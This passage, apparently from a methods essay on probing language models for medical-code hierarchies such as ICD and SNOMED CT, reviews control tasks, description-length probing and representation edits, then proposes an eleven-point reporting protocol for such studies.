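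*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control, so the control rewards pure memorization and doesn't resemble language. This matters less for disease names, which have one ICD chapter each, than for hospital notes, where the same disease can come with different principal diagnoses. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the minimum number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule gets a worse score even if its final accuracy is high, and the method doesn't require tuning the probe against a control task.

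Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate on parts of speech than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second-layer probes were more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which is also the concern with the early layers in the ICD-9 study.

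None of these controls shows that the model uses the information. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of grammar probe on 32 models and compared the probes' accuracy with how often each model preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. Across all the sentences, accuracy was not significantly related to the models' choices for any of the three. For some of the hardest sentences, they also checked whether the probe found the link that the grammar depended on. Its success matched the model's in only 40% to 60% of cases. A control probe trained on word meanings, not grammar, predicted performance on one grammatical task well, so an isolated correlation is weak evidence.

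Hierarchies of concepts show the same gap. In Qwen3 14B, Sakata and colleagues could read an organism's parent correctly 80% of the time, but edits along the same directions changed the model's preference only 12% of the time. The model may rely on other directions, or the edits may have been too crude.

A test of whether a model uses a representation should check that an edit changes its target, because an edit that does nothing will also preserve everything else. After editing a place's country, Sakata and colleagues tested whether the model kept the same continent when it should. The simplest method, based on average vectors, succeeded 86% to 87% of the time, slightly more than their own method. But it changed the country in only 12% to 29% of cases, so it preserved the continent partly because it had little effect.

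### A reporting protocol

A study that uses ICD or SNOMED CT to probe a language model should report enough for readers to distinguish these explanations:

1. **The edition.** Name the exact release and, for SNOMED CT, state whether the links are stated or inferred. Print code ranges beside category titles, which makes a shifted list like the one in the ICD-9 study easy to spot.
2. **The source of the labels.** Say whether they come from the published hierarchy, from codes assigned to patients, or from a grouping. If each note has one label, explain how the study chose it from the patient's codes.
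3. **The text.** Give the full prompt and its style, and say whether the model received names, codes or notes. For notes, list the sections removed.
4. **The groups of codes.** Before running the probe, mark each code as clean, residual, rule-dependent, relocated or having several parents, and decide how to count codes with more than one problem.
5. **The scoring rule.** Count any true parent as correct. Have experts review a sample of the unlisted pairs that the model accepts, since some may be true.
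6. **Results for each group.** Give the number of codes, the accuracy and its margin of error. Beside them, report a baseline that only compares words and, if diseases recur between training and test, a control task.
7. **Direct questions.** Report the same model's answers for every code, including the ones it got wrong, with the wording used.
8. **Other readouts.** Report at least two linear methods. If a non-linear or hyperbolic probe does better, give its accuracy on random labels too.
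9. **A rival grouping.** Name it before the test and report both scores on the diseases where the groupings differ.
10. **Evidence of use.** If the study claims that the model uses a direction, compare edits along it with edits along random and wrong-category directions of the same length.
11. **Individual predictions.** For tests on disease names, publish the predicted parent of every code, so that others can rescore the study when editors add a missing link or move a disease.
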